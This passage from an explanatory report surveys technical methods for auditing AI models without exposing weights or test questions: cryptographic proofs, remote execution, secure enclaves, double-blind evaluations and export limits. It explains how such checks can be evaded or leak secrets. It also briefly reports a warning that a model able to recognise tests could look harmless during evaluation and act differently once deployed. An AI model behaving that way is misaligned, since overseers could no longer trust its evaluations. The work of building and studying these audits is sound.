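Proofs have since been extended to language models, but they are slow to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving a single run took 388.3 seconds, though checking the proof took only 2.36 seconds and the proof was just 183 kilobytes. At that rate, one machine would need more than 13 days to prove 3,000 runs, the number of queries an auditor needs for a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand queries on average.

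The same paper offers a much faster method, in which the developer commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and the verifier checks it in 12.44 milliseconds. It is faster because it relies on assumptions about how neural networks behave instead of purely cryptographic ones. The proofs are also larger, megabytes instead of kilobytes, and they contain some of the model's actual activations and weights. An auditor who only wants to confirm that the right model answered might accept that, but a developer worried about its weights has to track how much each proof reveals.

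*NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer of the model separately, so that many machines can work at once. The total time is then the time to run the model plus the time to prove its slowest layer. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for models up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

Proving that a developer trained a model as it said is harder than proving that a model produced a particular answer. The newest work on this, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), estimates proving times for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. It timed individual operations on one Nvidia A100 chip, using made-up numbers and a single text of 512 tokens (word fragments), and added up the times. It did not prove a complete training run at any of these sizes, and real training repeats such operations over enormous quantities of text. The same set-up ran up to 70 times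 slower when other users were busy on the machine. Some openly published models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so proofs are still far from covering the training of a frontier model.

A valid proof can also fail to show what matters for oversight. A developer that has trained its model on the test questions can truthfully prove that the model passes. The proof also doesn't show which model the public is using, unless the developer also proves that the tested model produced its everyday answers or lets someone compare the deployed model with the commitment.

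### Joint approval

Flow governance concerns who can authorise a computation or change the rules. Trask and colleagues compare it to a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys. Digitally, the parties can split the key to the data so that, for example, two out of three holders must cooperate to use it. An auditor proposes a program, the key holders read it, and those who agree sign its fingerprint. The system runs only that exact program, and only once it has enough signatures.

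Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial in which UK AISI and Anthropic could each approve or refuse every computation in a secure enclave. Bluemke and colleagues suggest giving some control to outsiders such as funding bodies or groups that protect vulnerable people. The parties still have to choose a voting rule. Requiring unanimity gives the developer a veto, but under majority rule the others can use the developer's secrets over its objection.

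### Remote execution

Most trials so far have used something simpler than the full set of tools. OpenMined, a non-profit to which Trask belongs, builds free software called PySyft that lets an outsider's program run on data the outsider never sees. PySyft does over the internet much what an older practice in American government statistics does in person. Researchers with special sworn status enter a secure building, analyse sensitive data on its computers and leave without their results, which an employee reviews before sending them on.

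OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes an audit of a chat log from GPT-2. The owner puts the real log on a server along with mock data, which has the same columns and format but invented contents. The auditor downloads the mock data and uses it to write and test a program that scores the model's replies for toxicity. She submits the program with a description of its purpose. The owner reads the code, tries it on the mock data and may ask for changes. If the owner approves, the program runs on the real log and the auditor downloads the scores.

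In this basic version, the auditor has to trust that the log is genuine. OpenMined plans five versions of increasing complexity, and says the last would make it very hard for a company to fake or swap what the auditor is examining.

### The Christchurch Call study

The largest test of remote execution on commercial platforms grew out of the March 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded by forming the Christchurch Call, whose members promised, among other things, to examine whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards violent extremist material.

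Getting access took much longer than running the queries could have. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes a year of discussions with several companies, often with governments mediating, before a pilot was ready to announce. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter launched the pilot in September 2022, with OpenMined building it. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

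Twitter's machine-learning ethics team had already started a partnership with OpenMined. In *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*, the company said it hoped to move on to sharing the data its own analysts used. Mass layoffs then followed Elon Musk's purchase of the company. Gizmodo found about half a dozen members of the ethics team who said they had lost their jobs, and at least one suggested that the whole team was going. *OpenMined*, an entry in the British government's collection of AI assurance techniques, lists only Microsoft's LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion as platforms where the software was in place when the first phase ended in November 2023.

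Four outside researchers sent queries to the two platforms. The first gathered basic statistics so that the others could plan their projects. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. On Dailymotion, researchers also compared how suggestive each video was with how strongly the algorithm promoted it. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers found that it did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

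These findings came from data that outsiders could not otherwise have used, and Beers and Toner say the method spared both sides an extensive legal review. But none of the findings is about extremist content, which was the reason for the initiative. A skewed distribution is also hard to interpret alone, since some videos are more popular than others. The software was not mature either, and the British entry says nobody should pilot it on private data without OpenMined's help. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described a global research network as something the participants would like to build.

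### Do the tools remove the trade-off?

OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability* argues that auditors want "access to answers, not data", and that auditing need not set transparency against privacy or trade secrets. In a later post about the same consultation, OpenMined wrote that these technologies "can resolve this tension". Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as decisive reasons to refuse researchers.

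Others close to the work have made weaker claims. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* called the idea a thesis that the organisation was still testing. Trask and colleagues write that the methods "are not complete solutions in and of themselves". They claim that an overseer can learn more than before for the same loss of privacy, and the trials support that claim better than the claim that the trade-off has ended.

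One reason is that the company under audit still approves each question. It can refuse one, ask for a narrower one or take months to reply. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner also runs the program and looks at the result before releasing it. Owners have good reason to review the code, since a program that appears to compute an average could secretly extract a user's messages. But the review also lets a company block an answer that would embarrass it.

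Beers and Toner acknowledge this and argue that the law should intervene where companies refuse. They point to a bill in the US Congress, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to supply the information. Owners can also agree to automatically approve any query that stays within a privacy budget, so that their staff don't decide on individual queries, though owners still set the budget.

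The claim that auditors want answers also assumes that they know what to ask. Even a simple question can produce poor results. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, in which an evaluator searched more than 200,000 hidden training documents by keyword for three fairly harmless biological agents, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The search found 79% of the relevant documents for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. For influenza, it found only 57%, and about four in five of the documents it returned were irrelevant.

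The team could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody would know this, and an auditor who can't read the documents may never notice that her search missed nearly half of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents were about laboratory products and reagents, a pattern that someone reading a sample would spot quickly. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well a method works before running it remotely, and suggested that owners could release small samples for inspection. That would help, but it would require owners to disclose some of the data.

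PySyft accepts any Python program and auditors can ask follow-up questions, so they can explore, as the first Christchurch researcher did. But each exploratory question uses up some of the privacy budget, and needs approval unless the owner has automated approvals. OpenMined lists as one condition for success that auditors are satisfied with answers to specific questions, and incident investigators often aren't.

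The best argument for structured transparency is that the realistic alternative can be no access at all. According to the British entry, the Christchurch researchers would not have received the data without PySyft. For academics who depend on a company's goodwill, an answer to an approved question is much better than nothing. A regulator with the legal power to demand the log gives up more by accepting only answers. It therefore has good reason to insist on commitments made before the audit, a say in which programs run, and the right to read raw samples when an answer looks wrong.

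## How can auditors test a model they never hold?

An auditor usually has to reveal her unpublished test questions to the developer, because she queries the model through the developer's own service, which receives each question in plain text. She could keep the questions to herself if the developer gave her the weights, but developers almost never do. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has ever received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the task of protecting both sides "mutual privacy". Trask and colleagues describe a way to achieve it, the double-blind evaluation, which hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer.

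Keeping an auditor's questions secret matters even when the developer is honest. A company can sincerely promise not to store the questions, but a forgotten log may still end up in the next model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that, on their reading, found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 language models. Other work they cite found that such leaks inflate larger models' scores more than smaller models' scores.

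### How an enclave works

The operator of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory and can run a different program from the one a customer asked for. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer designed to prevent both.

The protection begins in the factory, where a chip maker such as Intel or AMD burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, or the maker mishandled the keys behind its certificates, an attacker could forge those signatures and the scheme would fail.

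Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. An engineer at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys kept only in the protected memory.

Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the data out itself. An enclave's software therefore leaves out remote login and keyboard and screen support, and limits outgoing messages. Users also need to know that this stripped-down software is what is running, which they check in three stages.

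As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next layer before passing control to it. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Together they form the trusted computing base, all the software in which a flaw could expose the data. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed report is the attestation. If someone at the cloud company alters a line of the operating system, its hash changes, and nobody without the chip's key can sign a report containing the old hash.

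A hash identifies a piece of software without revealing what the software does. Programmers solve this problem with reproducible builds, in which they publish the source code and a build process that always turns it into exactly the same file. Anyone can then read the code, build it and compare hashes. Not every user has to do this, since one outsider who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside Intel and AMD can check the lowest layers this way, because the companies keep their processors' internal code secret and users have to trust them for it. Users already rely on the same companies for the signatures, and since every customer gets the same internal code, a cloud operator can't use it to target one of them.

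Before sending anything in, each party checks the report for itself. It traces the report's signature back to the chip maker and confirms that the report contains a random number the party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. It also compares every hash with the value it expects. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The party encrypts its data with that key, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

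Trask and colleagues claim only that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to read the data or swap the program, not that the need for trust disappears. Their claim also assumes that the hardware resists attack, but researchers have shown several times that it does not.

### Sharing an enclave

This kind of enclave protects one customer from a cloud company. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers share an enclave, and each needs protection from the other.

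In the textbook version of this problem, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing what they own. They agree on a short public program that takes in two bank balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them runs the program in an enclave, and both check the attestation before sending in their balances. Since each has read the whole program, each knows what will happen to their balance.

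Developers and auditors often can't let each other read the whole audit program. The code that runs a model reveals much of its architecture, and an auditor's grading code may reveal what she is looking for. But neither side wants to approve code they can't read, because it could leak their secrets.

Trask and colleagues get round this by breaking the code into its smallest parts. A language model's code is a long series of elementary operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, from public libraries like PyTorch. The operations are public, so the developer's secret is only which ones the code uses and in what order. Adding two grids of numbers can't send a message over the internet, and neither can any sequence of such steps. The developer can black out the sensitive lines, and a program called syft-restrict checks that those lines use only operations from an approved list. The auditor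 can't read the lines, but she knows they can't send her questions out. She can hide her own code in the same way.

The approved list stops hidden code from sending data out directly, but it doesn't control what the code puts into the result. Hidden code could in principle disguise the auditor's questions in any output the developer receives, so both sides have to agree beforehand on who gets the result. The list also doesn't show that the hidden code runs the model the same way as the developer's public service.

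### The seven steps

The full procedure, which uses OpenMined's PySyft, goes as follows.

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor gathers her questions and any grading code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. This party gains the power to switch the enclave off and no other privilege.
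3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise on. If the model uses a standard interface, they can skip this step.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with the secret parts blacked out.
6. Each receives the other's code, with confirmation that the hidden parts keep to the approved list, and decides whether to approve it.
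7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed.

Unlike the owner in OpenMined's tutorial, the developer can't see the result first and withhold it if the parties agreed to send it only to the auditor. The developer can still refuse approval in step 6 and, if it started the enclave, shut the enclave down.

### The 2024 rehearsal

In 2024, Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined tried out an early version of this process with material that nobody needed to protect. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public OpenAI model, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of UK AISI's confidential tests.

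Each organisation ran its own server, which held its real and mock material. The enclave ran on a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first chip for running AI models to have enclave features. A researcher wrote the test using the mock material, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The two servers then sent the model and the data to the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

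With everyone already on a call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the test and get the result. Moving the material in, running the test and sending back the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants complained about how much technical detail they had to deal with and asked for something as simple as the padlock browsers show beside a secure web address.

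The 2024 trial used five rows and a tiny model, so it gives little indication of how long a real audit would take. It also left the model's architecture fully visible to the outside researcher, which is harmless for GPT-2 but would not be for a commercial model. Most importantly, neither organisation had risked a real secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial therefore fell short of the central goal.

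### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind and AVERI first took that risk in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI, the source of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, audited it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had founded AVERI as a non-profit that January. AVERI used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

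The pilot ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them in. Its staff decrypted the answers and graded them by hand, so AVERI did not need to hide any grading code. The answers revealed little about Gemini, which was already on sale.

In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Three concessions in the technical paper weaken this claim.

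The approved list did not cover some of Google's hidden code. Rewriting Gemini to use only public operations would have been too much work for the project, so Gemini still used some proprietary operations that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict. Google told AVERI about this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

The operating system also lacked a reproducible build. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild it and get the same hash.

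Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI relied on Google to confirm that Google's machine was running what the company had promised.

In Trask and colleagues' general argument, the user is at risk only if the cloud company and the chip maker conspire. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was not supposed to see the prompts. Google had also written some of the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. The arrangement still protects well against accidents, since prompts inside an encrypted enclave don't end up in a log and then in training data. To obtain them deliberately, someone at Google would have had to build a leak into code that many colleagues work on. The arrangement protects much less well against a developer determined to cheat. Using a neutral cloud company, as Microsoft was in 2024, would help, but Google would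 then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines.

The paper reports no attempt to break the protection and gives no benchmark scores. All 30 of its authors belong to organisations that took part, and half list Google among their affiliations. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and took no payment. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google's.

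The paper puts the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not a measurement on Gemini. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024, but don't report how long either took.

The choice of model also made the job easier. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* lists a preview from June 2025, and by March 2026 Google had published test results for a successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone, and the connections between those chips would also need encryption. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting held by FAR.AI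 and the Center for AI Safety, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many linked chips as their next step.

### Connecting the audit to the model people use

The seven steps don't show that the model in the enclave is the one that answers the public. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed at the University of Cambridge to close this gap. It uses enclaves at three points.

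The first enclave, which is optional, compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits into the limited memory available for the audit. The enclave then publishes an attestation with the hashes of both versions, which proves that the compressed model came from the original.

For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and test code. The auditor shows her code to the regulator but not to the developer. The code runs in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and produces one overall result. The enclave signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.

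When a member of the public later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which fetches the audit statement from the log and hashes the model the developer has loaded. If this hash doesn't match the one in the statement, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, the user receives each answer with a signed record that connects the question, the answer, the model and its audit result. She could take that record to a regulator if the answer showed that the audit had missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record to prove in court, after an accident, which audited model was controlling the car.

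They built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no graphics chip, so the model ran on ordinary processors with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, XSum has news articles to summarize, and ToxicChat has user messages that may provoke offensive replies. They then repeated the tests without an enclave on three setups: the same number of processor cores, a machine that cost the same to rent, and an Nvidia graphics chip with the weights at 16 bits.

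| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, same rent (8 cores) | Graphics chip, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

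The enclave made the model only about 10% slower on the same number of cores, but the cost per token more than doubled because Amazon's system reserves part of the machine and the team had to rent a larger one. Running without a graphics chip raised the cost far more than the enclave did. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip, but this ratio matches the four-core run without an enclave. Based on the figures in the table, the run with the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics chip.

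At the enclave's speed, an auditor would need nearly two days to get 3,000 answers of 100 tokens each, compared with about 25 minutes on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using graphics chips with enclave features could cut the overhead to about five times. That is still far above the 5% that Nvidia reports for the chip alone, and nobody has yet published a measurement from a complete audit on such chips.

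Compression makes the result harder to interpret, because the attestation proves that the compressed model in the enclave came from the 16-bit version but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered fewer MMLU questions correctly, partly because it could also take in less text at once. The two gave toxic replies at nearly the same rate, but 500 prompts are too few to show that compression makes no difference to safety. A rate of 2.4% is 12 replies out of 500, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 4.1%.

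Users also have to trust Amazon, which both designed the enclaves and runs the cloud, so faking an audit would not require a separate hardware maker and cloud provider to collude. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating the audit on several makers' hardware and letting users choose which attestation to trust. This would make the result harder to fake, but it would also put the weights and the questions in more enclaves, and breaking any one of them would be enough to leak both.

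The part of the design that identifies the running model may reach ordinary products before the rest. Participants at the AViD workshop considered it technically feasible and commercially useful, because it would also alert a developer if an intruder or a disloyal employee had tampered with its model. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to a particular set of weights.

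### Why a fair test can still mislead

Isaac and colleagues compare a contaminated benchmark to an exam whose questions a student has seen in advance. Even a student who hasn't seen the questions may have spent months on past papers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts in each language alongside 12,000 private ones for the official test. A developer can train its model on the practice prompts until it handles that style of request well. The model may then also do well on the private prompts, without being any safer when someone phrases a request in a way the test writers didn't expect.

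MLCommons itself warns that a good result means only that the test has not found critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. Its experts write clear-cut prompts that are easy to assess, whereas a malicious user may spread a request over several innocent-looking messages. Results also vary with the choice of prompts and the automatic graders' mistakes. AVERI's staff avoided those mistakes by grading Gemini's answers themselves, but the other problems remain.

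An enclave hides the test questions from the developer but not from the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can recognise tests and deceive could appear harmless throughout an evaluation and act differently once deployed. Using new, secret questions doesn't prevent this if they still resemble test questions.

A list of prompts also suits a chatbot better than an agent. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop that many existing methods fit poorly with systems that act by themselves over time. Enclaves keep the questions secret by blocking outgoing messages, but many agents need to browse the web or use other companies' services. The auditor would have to build imitations of these inside the enclave, which would give the model another chance to detect the test.

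Even a chatbot can cause harm that no set of prompts would reveal. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), who study how governments should evaluate AI, argue that static benchmarks reveal little about how a system performs in the real world or affects different groups. A model that refuses every dangerous prompt may still give poor advice to people who describe their symptoms in a second language. An auditor would have to look at actual use to discover this.

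Secrecy also makes it harder to fix the problems a test finds. Google saw neither AVERI's prompts nor Gemini's answers, so it depended on AVERI's report to learn what had gone wrong. Engineers have little to work with if the auditor reports only that the model sometimes helps with cyberattacks, but any prompts the auditor quotes are no longer secret and can't be reused in later tests. An auditor can release a few examples and replace them, as MLCommons does when it rotates prompts from its reserve, but someone has to keep writing new ones.

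Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including white-box access, so they can deal with models that recognise tests. AVERI graded only Gemini's answers, although the enclave had also computed the activations that produced them.

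## Can an enclave audit look inside the model, and what must still be trusted?

An auditor could in principle have studied Gemini's activations inside the enclave without ever holding the weights. Letting her take activations or gradients out would be riskier than letting her take out plain-English answers, which reveal little about the weights. Activations and gradients are computed directly from the weights, and someone with enough of them could calculate the weights.

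### Why internals give away the weights

Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers by a grid of weights. For example, a small step with two secret weights might turn the inputs *a* and *b* into *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*. If an auditor sees that the inputs 1 and 0 produce 3, and that 0 and 1 produce 5, she knows the weights are 3 and 5. Real inputs are rarely this simple, but she can find both weights from any two pairs of inputs that are not multiples of each other, because each pair and its output give her one equation.

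The same algebra works at full size. For a step with 8,000 inputs, someone who sees the inputs and outputs needs about 8,000 sufficiently different examples to solve for every weight, apart from rounding errors. A few long documents could supply that many.

Gradients can reveal weights even more directly. The gradient of the tiny step measures how much the output rises when each input rises by one, which is 3 for the first input and 5 for the second, the same numbers as the weights. In a whole model, a gradient mixes the weights of many layers, so they are much harder to recover, but it still carries information about them.

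An auditor who sees activations at only one point in the model has a much harder time working out the weights, because she lacks the other activations needed to solve for them. She also rarely needs the raw activations. For example, a probe that looks for lies turns thousands of activations into one score per reply, and she puts that score in her report.

### The glass-box design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a "de facto glass-box" evaluation, in which the auditor analyses the model's internals inside an enclave but can't read or remove the weights. She could look for abilities the model is suppressing, hidden mechanisms, or hazardous knowledge that the developer tried and failed to remove.

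The design adds two layers to the enclave. The first, an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, provides a standard set of measurements that an auditor may request. The second, a governed pipeline for egress control, uses rules and filters to limit which results may leave the enclave.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already argued that outside evaluators needed secure ways to study internals. Tlaie then developed an architecture of this kind at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four things that its interface lets an auditor do:

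- record activations;
- change activations and watch how the model's behaviour changes, which researchers call steering;
- see which of a model's specialised sub-networks, or "experts", handle each piece of text;
- compute gradients with respect to the input.

A fixed menu of measurements helps when an auditor can't plan every command in advance. An auditor hunting for a hidden trigger, for example, uses each result to decide what to try next. This problem did not arise in the Gemini pilot, because both sides approved everything before it ran. *INTCC* (2026), a design for interactive work in enclaves, points out that attestation covers the software present at launch and can't approve commands the analyst has not yet thought of. It therefore treats both the cloud company and the analyst as adversaries. The analyst also has reason to worry, because a developer that reviews every command learns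 what she is looking for.

With a standard interface, the developer can examine each permitted measurement once and let the auditor combine them as she likes. But individually harmless measurements may do harm when combined, as the equations above show, so someone has to keep count of everything that leaves the enclave.

### What an export limit can and can't stop

A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte. If an auditor may export 100 megabytes in total, at most 0.01% of that volume can get out, and a thief would need 10,000 such audits to copy the whole file. The limit has to cover every job and every auditor for as long as the weights are worth stealing, because a cap that resets daily only delays the theft. Compression also weakens the limit. If the thief could compress the weights to half a byte each, they would fill half a terabyte, and the same cap would let out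 0.02%.

The cap also means the auditor has to do her analysis inside the enclave and take out the conclusions. Suppose the model has 80 layers, and each produces 8,000 two-byte activations for every token. That is 1.28 megabytes per token, so 100 megabytes would hold the activations for 78 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. Conclusions take up much less space. A four-byte score for each of a million conversations is four megabytes.

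But a secret's value has little to do with its size. A description of a new training method might fill ten pages, and the 100-megabyte cap leaves room for more than 15 million words. If a developer has adapted its model with a small set of extra weights, the whole set could also fit under the cap.

A rival might prefer to use the same 100 megabytes for worked answers instead of weights. It could hold 12,500 answers of 8 kilobytes each, which the rival could use to train another model. That is far fewer than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three competitors of collecting, and it wouldn't reproduce a frontier model, but it might be enough to copy a narrow skill.

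Restricting the form of the results does more to prevent leaks than restricting their volume. Free text is much harder to police than numerical scores. If an auditor may export only whole-number scores from 0 to 99, each score carries less than seven bits of information, so a thousand of them can carry at most about 830 bytes, however she hides a message in them.

A tighter format, though, lets the auditor report less about anything unexpected. A developer that runs the filter could also block an embarrassing finding and call it a leak. The parties can guard against that by agreeing on the format before the audit and letting a neutral person read whatever the filter blocks.

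### The prototype

Pour Demain tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. The enclave software came from Tinfoil, the company for which McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote their account. To read the model's internals, Pour Demain used vLLM-Lens, a free tool from UK AISI. The tool is fast outside an enclave, where *vLLM-Lens* reports that it ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples in about two minutes, on models of 27 billion and 120 billion parameters.

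McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave adds 33–38% to GLM-5.1's running time with the tool attached. Their table gives 33.4% for that model, and the 38% figure seems to belong to another model whose running times they also list.

| How the model ran | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
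| Step by step, no inspection tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| Step by step, with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the overhead comes from how the inspection tool makes the model run. Normally, the main processor records the hundreds of operations needed to produce a token, then has the graphics chip replay the recording with a single instruction. The tool consists of small pieces of Python that copy out activations as each layer runs, and a replay skips them. So the tool turns the recording off, and the main processor has to send every instruction separately. In an enclave, the traffic between the two chips is encrypted, which adds a small overhead to each message.

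The percentages don't include the time added by running the model step by step. Based on the table's figures, inspecting the model inside the enclave took almost five times as long as running it normally outside one, and most of that slowdown would occur without any enclave. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event in Brussels that November, advertises "5–7% extra inference time" at this scale. That matches the enclave's overhead when the model runs normally, so an auditor who wants to read activations should expect a much larger slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could recover some of the time by running only the inspected layers step by step.

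Even a fivefold slowdown is tolerable for an audit of a few thousand questions. But the prototype doesn't show whether the method is secure. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test put no secrets at risk, and the published figures measure speed rather than how much a determined auditor could extract. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying enclaves as ready for production and the instrumentation layer as a design that still needs building and testing. It calls for a limited pilot facility. OpenMined's programme also lists a proposed European pilot.

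Developers have been slow to give auditors deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds solid agreement among academics that secure infrastructure can make such access possible, but also finds that practice lags behind. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January 2026 that outside access still depended on the developer's discretion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access to their risks and calls for shared access tiers. Shared tiers would at least spare each auditor from negotiating the basics again.

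### Joining several steps into one audit

A real audit may have more than one stage. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, separate enclaves compress the model, test it and serve it to the public. Each party has to know that the model it receives is the one the previous stage passed on. Designers have usually written a custom protocol for each arrangement and worked out the chain of trust from scratch.

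*Cove* instead offers a framework of reusable parts for joining attested computations into a workflow with several stages. Multiple parties can take part while keeping their weights, code and test data from one another. Each enclave would check the previous stage's signed statement and then add its own, so someone at the end could follow the statements back to the original weights without seeing the weights themselves.

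The paper applies the framework to three kinds of audit: confidential benchmarks, answers from a model whose capabilities an enclave has attested, and capability checks between two parties. The free reference version runs on Intel enclaves, and its developers have demonstrated the benchmark workflow from start to finish, which shows that the parts work together. But if an attacker forges the first statement in the chain, every later enclave can work correctly and still certify the wrong model.

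Listing who takes part and which programs run also does not keep those programs apart. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) argues that an existing platform, Cocos AI, lists participants, datasets and algorithms but does not stop two programs in the same enclave from colluding. The 2cVM design adds rules about which programs may interact and what data may leave during and after a run. A glass-box audit needs rules like these because the grading program should receive the model's answers but have no access to its weights.

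### Who could still cheat

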